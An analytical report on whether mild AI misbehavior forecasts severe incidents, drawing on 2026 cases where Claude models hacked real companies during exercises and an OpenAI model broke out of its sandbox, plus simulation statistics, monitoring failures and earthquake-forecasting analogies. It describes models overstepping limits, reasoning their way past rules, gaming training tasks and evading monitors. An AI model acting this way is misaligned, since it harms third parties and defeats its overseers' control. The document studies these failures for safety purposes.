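A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an error bar from about 26% to 52%, which is what 19 attacks in 50 runs would give. Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never carried it out. If each production model also had about 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 6%, far below the variant's.

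This comparison is an intervention because Anthropic changed the training and then observed the result. If Anthropic had only observed that models that hack more also attack more, the reason might have been that those models are more capable or more often suspect a simulation. Comparing two versions of the same model rules out most of these explanations, so the extra training very probably caused the attacks.

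The intervention does not prove that hacking itself leads to attacks. In the coding experiment that thezvi describes, the wider misbehavior disappeared when the training presented hacking as acceptable, even though the model still learned to hack. Two models can therefore produce the same flags for gaming tests even though only one is more likely to do anything worse. Counting the flags can't distinguish them, but someone who knows how the developer trained the models might be able to.

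The intervention also doesn't show that mild flags predict severe acts among ordinary models. Anthropic ran two other simulations on the same eight production models. In one, a hacking exercise had no solution within the permitted limits, and Anthropic counted severely harmful acts such as planting a malicious program or breaking into a third party's system. In the other, models could finish their coding tasks only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them.

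| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If one disposition caused both behaviors, models that try to leave the sandbox more often should also commit severe acts more often. The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Mythos 5 did badly on both, but Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox and still committed a severe act in a third of the exercises. Eight models are too few to rule out a link, since a true correlation of up to about 0.7 in either direction could produce this result. But these results give no grounds for assuming that a model's record on one kind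 of misbehavior predicts its record on another.

One weakness of the simulations is that, in the hacking exercise, models committed severe acts only when they had correctly stated that some part of the situation was fake. Anthropic also points out that the software running the exercise tries to provoke bad behavior, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

The missing evidence is a comparison within one production model. Researchers would take sessions in which the model gamed a test and similar sessions in which it did not, continue both with the same kind of opportunity for harm, and count the severe acts. This would directly measure how much more likely severe acts are after the model games a test. Anthropic's risk report gives a reason not to expect a large difference. Anthropic has trained misaligned models on purpose, but small changes to its normal training have not readily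 produced coherent misalignment. It tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much weaker than its current ones.

### Attempts beyond a model's ability

Some flags record failures. An agent tries to guess an administrator's password, gets nowhere, and goes back to its task. The attempt does no harm, but the next version of the model may succeed. For harm to occur, as Anthropic's risk report puts it, a model has to attempt the action and the attempt has to work:

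$$\text{rate of incidents} = \text{rate of attempts} \times \text{chance that an attempt succeeds}$$

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 such attempts a month and one in 100,000 succeeds. The company should expect an incident about once every eight years. If a new model makes as many attempts but one in 1,000 succeeds, the company should expect an incident every month. The flags would arrive at the same rate as before, so the change would not show up in a count of flags or in a comparison with a clustering baseline.

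The two factors can also move in opposite directions. The April 2026 risk report calls Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, which should mean fewer attempts. But it rates the overall risk higher than for earlier models, though still very low, partly because the model is better at working around restrictions.

Failed attempts are therefore a useful signal only when combined with a test of ability. Before release, a company can tell the new model to carry out the same action in an isolated copy of the system and count how often it succeeds. Multiplying this success rate by the old model's rate of attempts gives a forecast of the incident rate before any incident happens. The forecast can be wrong because it assumes the new model will try as often as the old one. Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, so the company should measure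 attempts again for each model.

This signal indicates that risk will rise when the company switches to the new model, whereas a burst points to a particular week. Because the company chooses the date of the switch, it has time to fix whatever encouraged the attempts before then.

### Estimating severe acts without waiting for them

For each of these mechanisms, we still need to know how often a mild event becomes a severe one. The earlier burst example assumed one severe event per 10,000 flags. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such rates from a sample that contains no severe events.

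An ordinary safety test records whether each reply was harmful. If 1,000 replies are all harmless, the tester learns only that the rate of harmful replies is probably below about 3 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues instead measure how close each query came to producing the harmful behavior. They use its *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model would produce that behavior if it answered the query again. Testers can estimate this by collecting many answers or, for a specific harmful sentence, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

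Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries, so the method studies how the worst one gets worse as the number of queries grows. If $p(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, the method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln p(n) = K n^{-d}$$

and estimates the constants $K$ and $d$ from the ten worst queries in the test. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 query has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries has thereby produced a forecast for 100,000.

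Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on Claude models. They generated up to 100,000 queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological instructions, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results for larger sets. They did the same with system prompts, a model's standing instructions, to see how many would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. For comparison, they also fitted a standard bell curve to a transformed version of all the probabilities in the test, not just the highest. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

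| What they forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries that regularly elicit a harmful keyword (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | factor of 11 | factor of 13,000 |

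These errors are large, but a few very bad forecasts raise the averages. For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and that share rose to 86% when the method used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the rival method. In a smaller and more realistic test, which counted any answer containing a key term instead of one exact sentence, the typical error was a factor of 1.5.

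With an error of a factor of ten, the method couldn't distinguish a gain of 1.3 from a gain of 2, but it would still be much better than having no estimate. OpenAI's moderate alerts are consistent with any rate from zero to at least three severe events per 1,000. An estimate of one in 100,000, give or take a factor of ten, would rule out most of the worrying rates in that range.

The method could also help test precursors. A company could replay sessions from just after a flag, and similar sessions without one, and estimate the elicitation probability of a severe act in each group. The ratio of the two would estimate the flag's gain, even if no severe act had occurred. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability so far to gauge how close a model is to some behavior and how much longer it can run at low risk.

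The probability of a rare failure is harder to estimate for agents. Jones and colleagues tested single replies and multiple-choice questions, while a serious break-in can take an agent hundreds of steps. Sampling whole sessions repeatedly takes a lot of compute, and the probability of one exact sequence of steps does not indicate how likely the agent is to reach the same outcome by any route. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies methods for estimating probabilities too small to find by random sampling, such as searching for inputs that produce the rare output, but only on small models.

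The forecasts also depend on future queries resembling the ones in the test, but attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. Estimates of severe acts from replays are also likely to have large errors where the replay leaves out something the agent would have found in the real system, as happened with OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking.

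## What do the AI incidents of 2026 show about warning signs?

Anthropic's four incidents are among the best-documented cases of serious misbehavior by AI agents, so they are a natural place to look for warning signs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers how the models behaved during the attacks, what they had done in training, and how other models acted in simulated repeats. It is the company's account of its own failures, and the researchers chose most of their measurements after they knew how each run had ended.

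### Four break-ins during tests

In each incident, one copy of Claude was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which systems were off limits. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

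In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. The model then took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's private information.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions failing to solve the exercise before it came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional company in its exercise. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere, decided that the internet it could reach was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognized the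 company's name.

Anthropic is most concerned about the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and through one of them the model reached a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

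In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had been told something false about their environment. By September it had identified two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads the evidence selectively so that it can carry on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The company also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Closing the network connection would be enough if the July explanation were complete, but a tendency in the model could also appear in other settings.

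METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report. The investigation could add a great deal because METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and could use them to count how often the same mild signs appeared in runs that ended harmlessly.

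### What Anthropic had seen before

Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials during a task. Neither example could have been a warning sign of the January incident, because Mythos Preview was still in training in February and Fable 5 is newer. They could at most have been warning signs of the later incidents.

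The tests before release did not show that anything this serious was likely. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its limits and that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. An audit can miss a severe tendency if none of its scenarios gives the model both a reason and an opportunity to act on it.

One possible warning appeared in the alignment tests of two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained only the first version on tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. The second version did slightly worse on the tests, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees also found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it, a decision the company now considers a mistake.

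In a later experiment, Anthropic took a partly trained Mythos 5 and finished its training with more of these tasks. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The new version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen. A test for biased reasoning might therefore have shown a clear difference before release, but Anthropic did not measure such reasoning closely until the incidents.

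Anthropic's automated monitors flag training tasks in which a model can earn its reward by cheating. Anthropic acknowledged in August that, in some cases, human reviewers had dismissed a flag as a false positive and left a flawed task in use. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents, though it has not found a single root cause. In the spring it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various problems, so any one of those flags was weak evidence of a coming break-in.

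Mild biased reasoning is also too common for its presence alone to be a warning. Anthropic found it in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for every model it compared, so only the amount of it could distinguish a dangerous model from the others.

### Did the models with more mild misbehavior do worse?

Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model recognized a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. For four models, the rate of such episodes can be compared with the share of runs in the simulated hacking exercise in which the model committed a severely harmful act.

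| Model | Mild biased reasoning, early in training | Mild biased reasoning, late in training | Simulated runs with a severely harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 33% |

Ranking the models by their late rates would have made Mythos 5 look the safest, but it was by far the worst. The correlation between late rates and severe acts is −0.95. For early rates it is +0.81, but the positive correlation, which would suggest that mild biased reasoning is a good predictor, depends entirely on Mythos 5. Without that model, the correlation for early rates is −0.93.

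Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a useless measure would rank them perfectly about 4% of the time. Anthropic also measured the rates midway through training. If the three sets of rates were independent, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one ranked the models perfectly by luck.

More models would help, but the rates would still be hard to compare because each comes from a different mix of training tasks. Suppose 10% of one model's tasks contain a loophole, and the model exploits 20% of those loopholes. Another model has loopholes in only 4% of its tasks but exploits 50% of them. Both have a rate of 2%, although the second model is two and a half times as likely to exploit a loophole when there is one. A fall in the rate during training could likewise mean that the model had improved or that fewer of its tasks contained loopholes.

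Mythos Preview also gives reason to doubt the early rates. It had the highest early rate of any model in the comparison, 4.1%, but Anthropic did not include it in the simulated hacking exercise. In a separate set of 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, it averaged about 2.4 on the ten-point scale, well below Mythos 5. Those scenarios don't reliably predict severe acts either, since Opus 4.6 scored worse on them than Mythos 5 but committed severe acts about a quarter as often.

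The mild behavior may have been the wrong kind to warn of the incident. In 42% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned that the tests would not check whether it had followed a rule. Only 0.5% involved the excuse it used in the incident, that none of this was real.

A narrower measure counts reckless or dishonest acts that a model excused in this way during certain website and computer tasks. Early in its training, Mythos 5 did this in about 0.65% of episodes, several times the late rate of any model on the chart. This is the most promising of the measures, but the chart has no early rates for the other models, and Anthropic looked for this behavior because it already knew about the incident. By late training, Mythos 5's rate had fallen to 0.14%, below Opus 5's 0.21%. Across the five models with both figures, the rank correlation between late rates and severe acts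 is about −0.1.

Attempts to leave a sandbox, a more serious kind of misbehavior, predicted severe acts no better. Their rank correlation with severe acts across eight models was zero, as the previous section reported. The ordinary correlation, which uses the percentages instead of the ranks, is about 0.2, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The positive value again depends on Mythos 5, and without that model the correlation is about −0.3.

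These calculations use the values in Anthropic's chart. According to a caption, Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the chart shows 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the caption were right, Mythos 5 would be the worst model in both tests.

The simulated exercise does not closely match the real incidents either. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs but committed severe acts in only 22% of its simulated runs. Claude Opus 4.8 committed severe acts in 39% of its simulated runs but appears in none of the four incidents. Opus 4.7 may have had more runs in the misconfigured environments, and without the run counts, nobody can tell whether it was more dangerous or only had more opportunities.

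### Signs during the runs

Staff watching the runs live would have had much more time to respond to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 noted at its 81st action that it seemed to be on the real internet, and it published the harmful software around its 1,400th. Opus 4.7 began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company. A reviewer checking in once an hour might have stopped Mythos 5, but probably not Opus 4.7.

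The model's own account would have been a poor warning, because its answers were most reassuring just as the harm began. Anthropic's researchers later paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions could affect real systems. Soon after it had decided to publish the software, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions could. By the time it published, almost none did.

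When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions. This suggests that a monitor should assess an agent's situation from its tool results before reading the agent's explanation.

Anthropic also checked which of its existing safeguards would have reacted. The classifiers that block hacking requests in its public products flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of three transcripts, including many from before the models reached the internet. But the exercises require hacking, so the classifiers would probably flag harmless runs just as readily. Anthropic does not use them in such tests because they flag too much. Another safeguard, which reviews each of a coding agent's actions before the agent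 takes it, would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal research model. To calculate gains from these percentages, Anthropic would need the same rates for exercises that ended without harm.

Three of the four incidents began after the agent could not complete its exercise. The early Opus 4.6 had broken its target, the research model's target had shut down, and Opus 4.7 had run out of approaches to try. Such a failure could be a useful precursor, but capture-the-flag exercises are hard, and many runs must fail without causing harm.

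One experiment suggests that the lack of a way to quit was part of the cause, at least for the research model. Anthropic replayed that model's run from the point where it found its target gone, but told the model it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It quit within four turns every time, whereas in the original run it had gone on to break into a company. The January model's eight attempts to quit also support this explanation. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an exercise can be solved before they run it.

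Replays also overturned an encouraging sign. In July, Anthropic had noted that only its newest model, the research model, stopped when it realized that its target was real, which Anthropic considered consistent with more advanced models responding better. But when the researchers restarted the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in each further set of ten actions, it would have about a 57% chance of continuing for 100 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued for much longer.

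### A gain of 52

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts provides enough data to calculate a gain. The filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and all four known incidents were among them. The flag's gain over a constant rate is therefore

$$G = \frac{4 / 9.2\text{ million}}{4 / 481\text{ million}} = \frac{481}{9.2} \approx 52$$

A gain of 52 is larger than most of the earthquake alarm gains discussed earlier. Yet only one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts led to an incident, because the rate among all transcripts was one in 120 million.

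The flag's gain also measures detection after the fact, because the filter searched finished transcripts. A model cannot break into an outside company without leaving signs of internet access, so the hit rate was close to 100% almost by definition, and the gain mainly reflects how few transcripts contain such signs. To measure forewarning, Anthropic would have to cut each transcript off before the break-in began and then run the filter.

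The hit rate is also uncertain, because four hits out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%, which would lower the gain to about 21. The 40% bound is valid only if the four incidents are a fair sample, but Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the scan. An incident that the filter missed would not appear in the calculation.

Incidents were about 2,500 times as common among the cyber evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet as among all 481 million transcripts. Staff could have known the type of task and the possible state of the network before any of the runs started, and this information raised the probability of an incident about 50 times as much as the filter did. They could not have used it to predict which run or week would have an incident, but they could have used it to decide which environments to check.

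### If someone had found the January incident in January

Anthropic discovered the January incident in August, after the other three. All four happened in environments from one partner, Irregular, and the early Opus 4.6 reached the internet by the same route the research model used months later. If staff had read the January transcript right away, they would have learned that the isolation did not work.

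This would have been a strong warning of the failed-safeguard kind. If nobody had repaired the fault and incidents had then occurred at the rate Anthropic later measured, one per 47,000 runs, the chance of at least one more incident in the next 100,000 runs would have been about 88%. Staff could not have known that rate in January, but they would not have needed it to decide to close the connection. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

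A message from Anthropic to Irregular in January might have prevented incidents at several companies. OpenAI reports that its models also reached the public internet because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, and Meta blamed the same problem for its case. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that unintended internet access in its environments led some models to take offensive actions in the real world.

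Treating the January incident as a warning sign might not have improved on the forecasts of a good clustering baseline, because a baseline that allows for shared faults would already forecast more incidents after the first until someone repaired the fault. The incident would still have been useful because it pointed to a fault that staff could repair.

Staff would probably have learned less about the models. Anthropic considers this incident the least worrying of the four, largely because the model kept trying to quit. In January, reviewers would most likely have blamed the open connection and the broken exit command, much as they blamed operations in July. Repairing both would not have changed how Mythos 5 behaves on the real internet. When the UK's AI Security Institute later gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, the model again took a series of unauthorized actions.

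The incident went unnoticed partly because Anthropic generally ran automated checks on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the runs, though it watched some high-risk evaluations live. If the sample had been 1%, the chance of including the January run would have been 1%, and the chance of including at least one of the seven runs in all four incidents would have been about 7%. A random sample that small works well for finding common problems, but it will usually miss one that occurs in seven runs out of more than 100,000.

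Public records don't help analysts reconstruct the order of events. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) dates the Mythos 5 case to July 30, the day Anthropic announced it, because the company did not disclose when it happened. An analyst who took July 30 as the date of the break-in could mistake an event that followed the break-in for a warning sign.

### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI had a clearer warning and acted on it by pausing a long-running model, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's public rules called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted the results publicly.

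OpenAI writes that earlier models would simply stop and return to the user when they met such a limit, but also that they were less persistent and "did not manage to find vulnerabilities". These statements suggest different accounts of what the models did. If they never looked for a way out, their logs contained no sign of what was coming. If they looked and failed, the logs contained failed attempts, which someone could have combined with a forecast of the next model's persistence.

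Persistence alone can greatly increase a model's chance of getting past a barrier. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. A model that gives up after three attempts gets through about 3% of the time, while an equally skilled model that makes 100 attempts gets through 63% of the time. A test that measures success over a short session would greatly underestimate the second model's chance of success.

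The model's behavior gave some warning during the session. It took an hour to get out, which was enough time for a monitor that could interrupt it, but one that read the transcript after the session ended would have been too late. OpenAI's new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI introduced it partly because, in another case, the model got around a security scanner through steps that each looked acceptable on their own.

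By July 20, access had been back for several weeks and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. When its agents attacked Hugging Face that month, the company therefore already knew that a persistent model might break out of its sandbox. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's later admission that early signs of misbehavior "could have triggered an earlier response".

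It is still unclear how much those early signs raised the probability of an attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI to investigate. According to Redwood Research (2026), they focused on July 7 to 13 and excluded earlier incidents from training. To look for a precursor, one would examine those earlier incidents and similar ones that were not followed by an attack.

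### Useful warnings or patched symptoms?

Anthropic calls the summer's incidents "valuable warning shots", and the case for that view is good. The harm was limited, and the companies learned about weaknesses in their models and environments and changed how they work. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, also called the attack a major warning shot but added that it might be the last.

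A warning is useful only if developers respond by fixing the underlying cause. thezvi, a blogger who writes about AI, gave OpenAI credit for pausing its model and describing the failures openly, but objected that the company had mostly improved its ability to catch escape attempts. The model still prioritized finishing its task over following its instructions. If developers keep patching the latest problem without changing that tendency, a more capable model will eventually find a way to escape that the monitors don't cover. Similarly, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents.

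The criticism is not entirely fair, because OpenAI also changed the model. Its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and training them to remember better kept them within their limits for longer. thezvi doubts that forgetting was the real problem. One test would be to remind the model of its instructions just before each decision and count how often it still tries to escape its limits.

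In a similar test on Mythos 5, Anthropic's researchers replayed the run and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task had not named. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Reminders help, so forgetting or inattention may be part of the problem. But the model's own activity soon outweighed the instruction, which fits thezvi's suspicion that something stronger than forgetfulness is involved.

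Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has addressed part of the cause. Biased reasoning is much rarer in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than in older models, and Anthropic was not tracking it closely when it trained them, so it cannot simply have trained them to pass that test. The experiment with extra practice tasks also reduced biased reasoning in scenarios that Anthropic had kept out of training. But both new models committed severe acts in about a third of the simulated hacking exercises, though only when they had correctly stated that the environment was fake.

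Critics also doubt that the companies would notice the next problem on their own. Anthropic's August risk report argues that the company's monitoring would probably reveal serious misalignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi replied that the company had missed three intrusions until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents and added a live monitor that stops a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The live monitor reliably caught the behavior from the incidents in tests, but Anthropic had already seen those incidents when it built the monitor.

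The same limitation will affect the simulated hacking exercise and sandbox scenarios that Anthropic has added to the standard safety tests for every new model. As developers adjust their training in response to the results, good scores will become weaker evidence that a model would behave well in situations nobody has thought to simulate. Outside evaluators could keep some scenarios secret from the developers and compare a model's scores on those with its scores on the familiar ones. If a new model did well only on the familiar scenarios, the developers would have corrected its behavior in those scenarios without fixing the underlying cause.

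## When is a raised probability worth acting on?

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether an alert about suspicious agents justified stopping an evaluation. Knowing the alert's exact probability gain would not have settled the question, because a large gain over a tiny base rate still leaves a tiny probability. Anthropic's filter for internet access had a gain of 52, yet only one in 2.3 million of the transcripts it flagged led to an incident. Whether such a small probability justifies a response depends on the downsides of responding and how much harm the response would prevent.

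### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a response costs $C$ whether or not an incident is coming, and avoids a loss of $L$ if one is. If the probability of an incident is $p$, the response saves $pL$ on average. It is worthwhile when $pL$ is greater than $C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

*Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Douglas and Azarbakht, 2020) applies this rule to earthquake precautions. Taking down a heavy shop sign costs about $20 for an hour's work. Leaving it up during strong shaking carries an expected loss of $10,000, based on a 1% chance of killing someone and a value of $1 million per life. Removing the sign therefore makes sense if the probability of strong shaking is above 0.2%. Evacuating a town costs far more. Flood and hurricane forecasts often reach probabilities that justify it, but earthquake forecasts rarely do.

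The same reasoning applies to the example log with a burst of 20 flags. If one flag in 10,000 is severe and triggered flags follow after a day on average, the probability of a severe event in the next week is about 0.63%, compared with 0.35% in an average week. Suppose a severe event would cost $100 million and the company has three possible responses. The figures in the table are invented, and each row counts only the additional loss its response avoids beyond the responses in the rows above.

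| Response for one week | Cost | Further loss avoided | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review of flagged sessions | $20,000 | $20 million | 0.1% |
| Human approval of risky actions | $200,000 | $40 million | 0.5% |
| Pausing the model | $8 million | $40 million | 20% |

At a probability of 0.63%, closer review saves $126,000 on average and costs $20,000, so the company should do it. Pausing the model would save $252,000 on average but cost $8 million, so the company should keep it running.

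The burst changes only the decision about human approval, the only one of the three with a threshold between the two probabilities. Closer review is already worthwhile at 0.35%, so the company should do it every week, and pausing isn't worthwhile at either probability. Douglas and Azarbakht similarly argue that where a precaution is worthwhile at the ordinary level of hazard, people should take it without waiting for a forecast. A signal with a small gain can therefore affect few decisions, even if the gain is real.

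The company also has to count losses to others. The break-ins of 2026 harmed outside organizations as well as the developers. If half of the $100 million would fall on outsiders and the company ignored that half, every threshold in the table would double, and human approval would no longer seem worthwhile after the burst.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

Italian officials faced a decision of this kind in 2009, when small earthquakes became more frequent around the city of L'Aquila. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting after the disaster that followed, recounts in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) that a local technician had been issuing predictions based on radon gas. At least two were false alarms, but they worried people enough that some left their towns.

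On March 31, the day after a magnitude 4 earthquake, the government's Major Risk Commission met in L'Aquila. It concluded there was no reason to consider a sequence of small earthquakes "a sure predictor of a strong event". At a press conference before the meeting, a civil protection official who was not a seismologist said there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy.

Late on April 5, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake shook the city. People in the region often spend the night outdoors after such a shock, but Vincenzo Vittorini remembered the official assurances and persuaded his family to stay in their apartment. A few hours later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people, including his wife and daughter, who died when their building collapsed.

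The Major Risk Commission's conclusion was correct, although the claim about released energy was wrong. Jordan estimated that the odds against a large earthquake were still more than 100 to 1 a week before it struck. But the small earthquakes had raised its probability by a large factor, perhaps as much as 100, and the officials did not emphasize this or advise people how to prepare. Instead they tried to answer the yes-or-no question of whether a larger earthquake was coming, and many residents took the answer as a promise that it was not.

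Jordan's commission found that the short-term probability of a large earthquake usually stays low even when it rises far above its long-term level. Models of earthquake clustering can put it at 100 to 1,000 times that level, but it typically remains below 1% a day.

Later calculations for L'Aquila fit this pattern. *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016) estimated the daily probability of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more. Two versions of ETAS gave probabilities of 0.005% and 0.01% just before the mainshock. The paper gives the long-term probability as 0.002% a day, but its estimate of one such earthquake every 1,200 years works out at about 0.0002%. Relative to that lower figure, clustering alone raised the probability by a factor of roughly 20 to 45.

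When Gulia and colleagues also let the b-value change as the share of larger earthquakes grew, the probability peaked at 0.45%, which would have justified a short evacuation by their cost-benefit calculation. Without that adjustment, the case for evacuation was weak. They also made the calculation afterward, for a sequence already known for its falling b-value. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective and recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and the poorest soil.

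Experts still disagreed about whether the officials should have done more. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network (PNSN), in *Keystone Cops: Italy Prosecutes Seismologists for Failure to Predict Deadly Quake*, estimated that the hazard was 100 to 1,000 times too low to justify evacuating even the weakest buildings, and called staying put good advice. Grandori and Guagenti (2009), in *Prevedere i terremoti* ("Predicting earthquakes"), argued that a false alert would have done almost no harm because people were already anxious. By an alert, they meant that officials would calmly explain the higher risk, choose assembly points, plan how to evacuate hospitals, and perhaps advise people to leave damaged houses.

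Both views can be right because they concern different actions. Evacuating a city makes sense only if the probability of a disaster is high, but choosing assembly points makes sense even if it is very low.

The two sides also started from different probabilities. Grandori and Guagenti used counts from other Italian regions, where a strong earthquake soon followed about 2% of comparable shocks. The higher ETAS estimate was only 0.07% over a week. The estimates cover different magnitudes and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to change decisions. A precaution that costs 1% of the loss it avoids is worth taking at 2% but not at 0.07%. According to Grandori and Guagenti, the minutes of the March 31 meeting contain no numerical probability.

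### Italy's forecasting system

Italy now has a system that calculates such probabilities every midnight and after each earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more. It combines ETAS with two related models to forecast earthquakes over the following week in 8,993 small areas. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) reviews the system's first ten years. The main test covers forecasts made in real time from January 2013 to May 2020, a period with 172 target earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more.

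The forecasts generally matched what happened, but they were too low during a destructive sequence in central Italy in 2016 and 2017. Strong earthquakes hid many of the small ones, which the models use to estimate further triggering. A company whose reviewers fall behind during a burst of anomalies would likewise get its worst underestimates when it most needed the forecast. The test also provides little evidence about rare, destructive earthquakes, because most earthquakes of magnitude 4 do no serious damage.

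The system doesn't issue alarms, but Spassiani and colleagues calculated how alarms would have performed. Alarms wherever the weekly probability exceeded 0.0028% would have covered 24% of all areas and weeks and caught 95% of the earthquakes, for a gain of about 4. If each area in each forecast counts as a separate alarm, an earthquake would have followed only about one alarm in 4,300. Alarms above a threshold of 0.01% would have covered about 5% of areas and weeks and caught about 80% of the earthquakes.

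Spassiani and colleagues do not recommend a threshold, because the choice involves social, economic and political questions that scientists have no authority to settle. Jordan's commission also wanted scientists to provide probabilities and officials to weigh the costs. An AI company could likewise have one team calculate the probability and another group decide how much disruption is acceptable. The managers who would have to explain a pause should not be able to adjust the probability.

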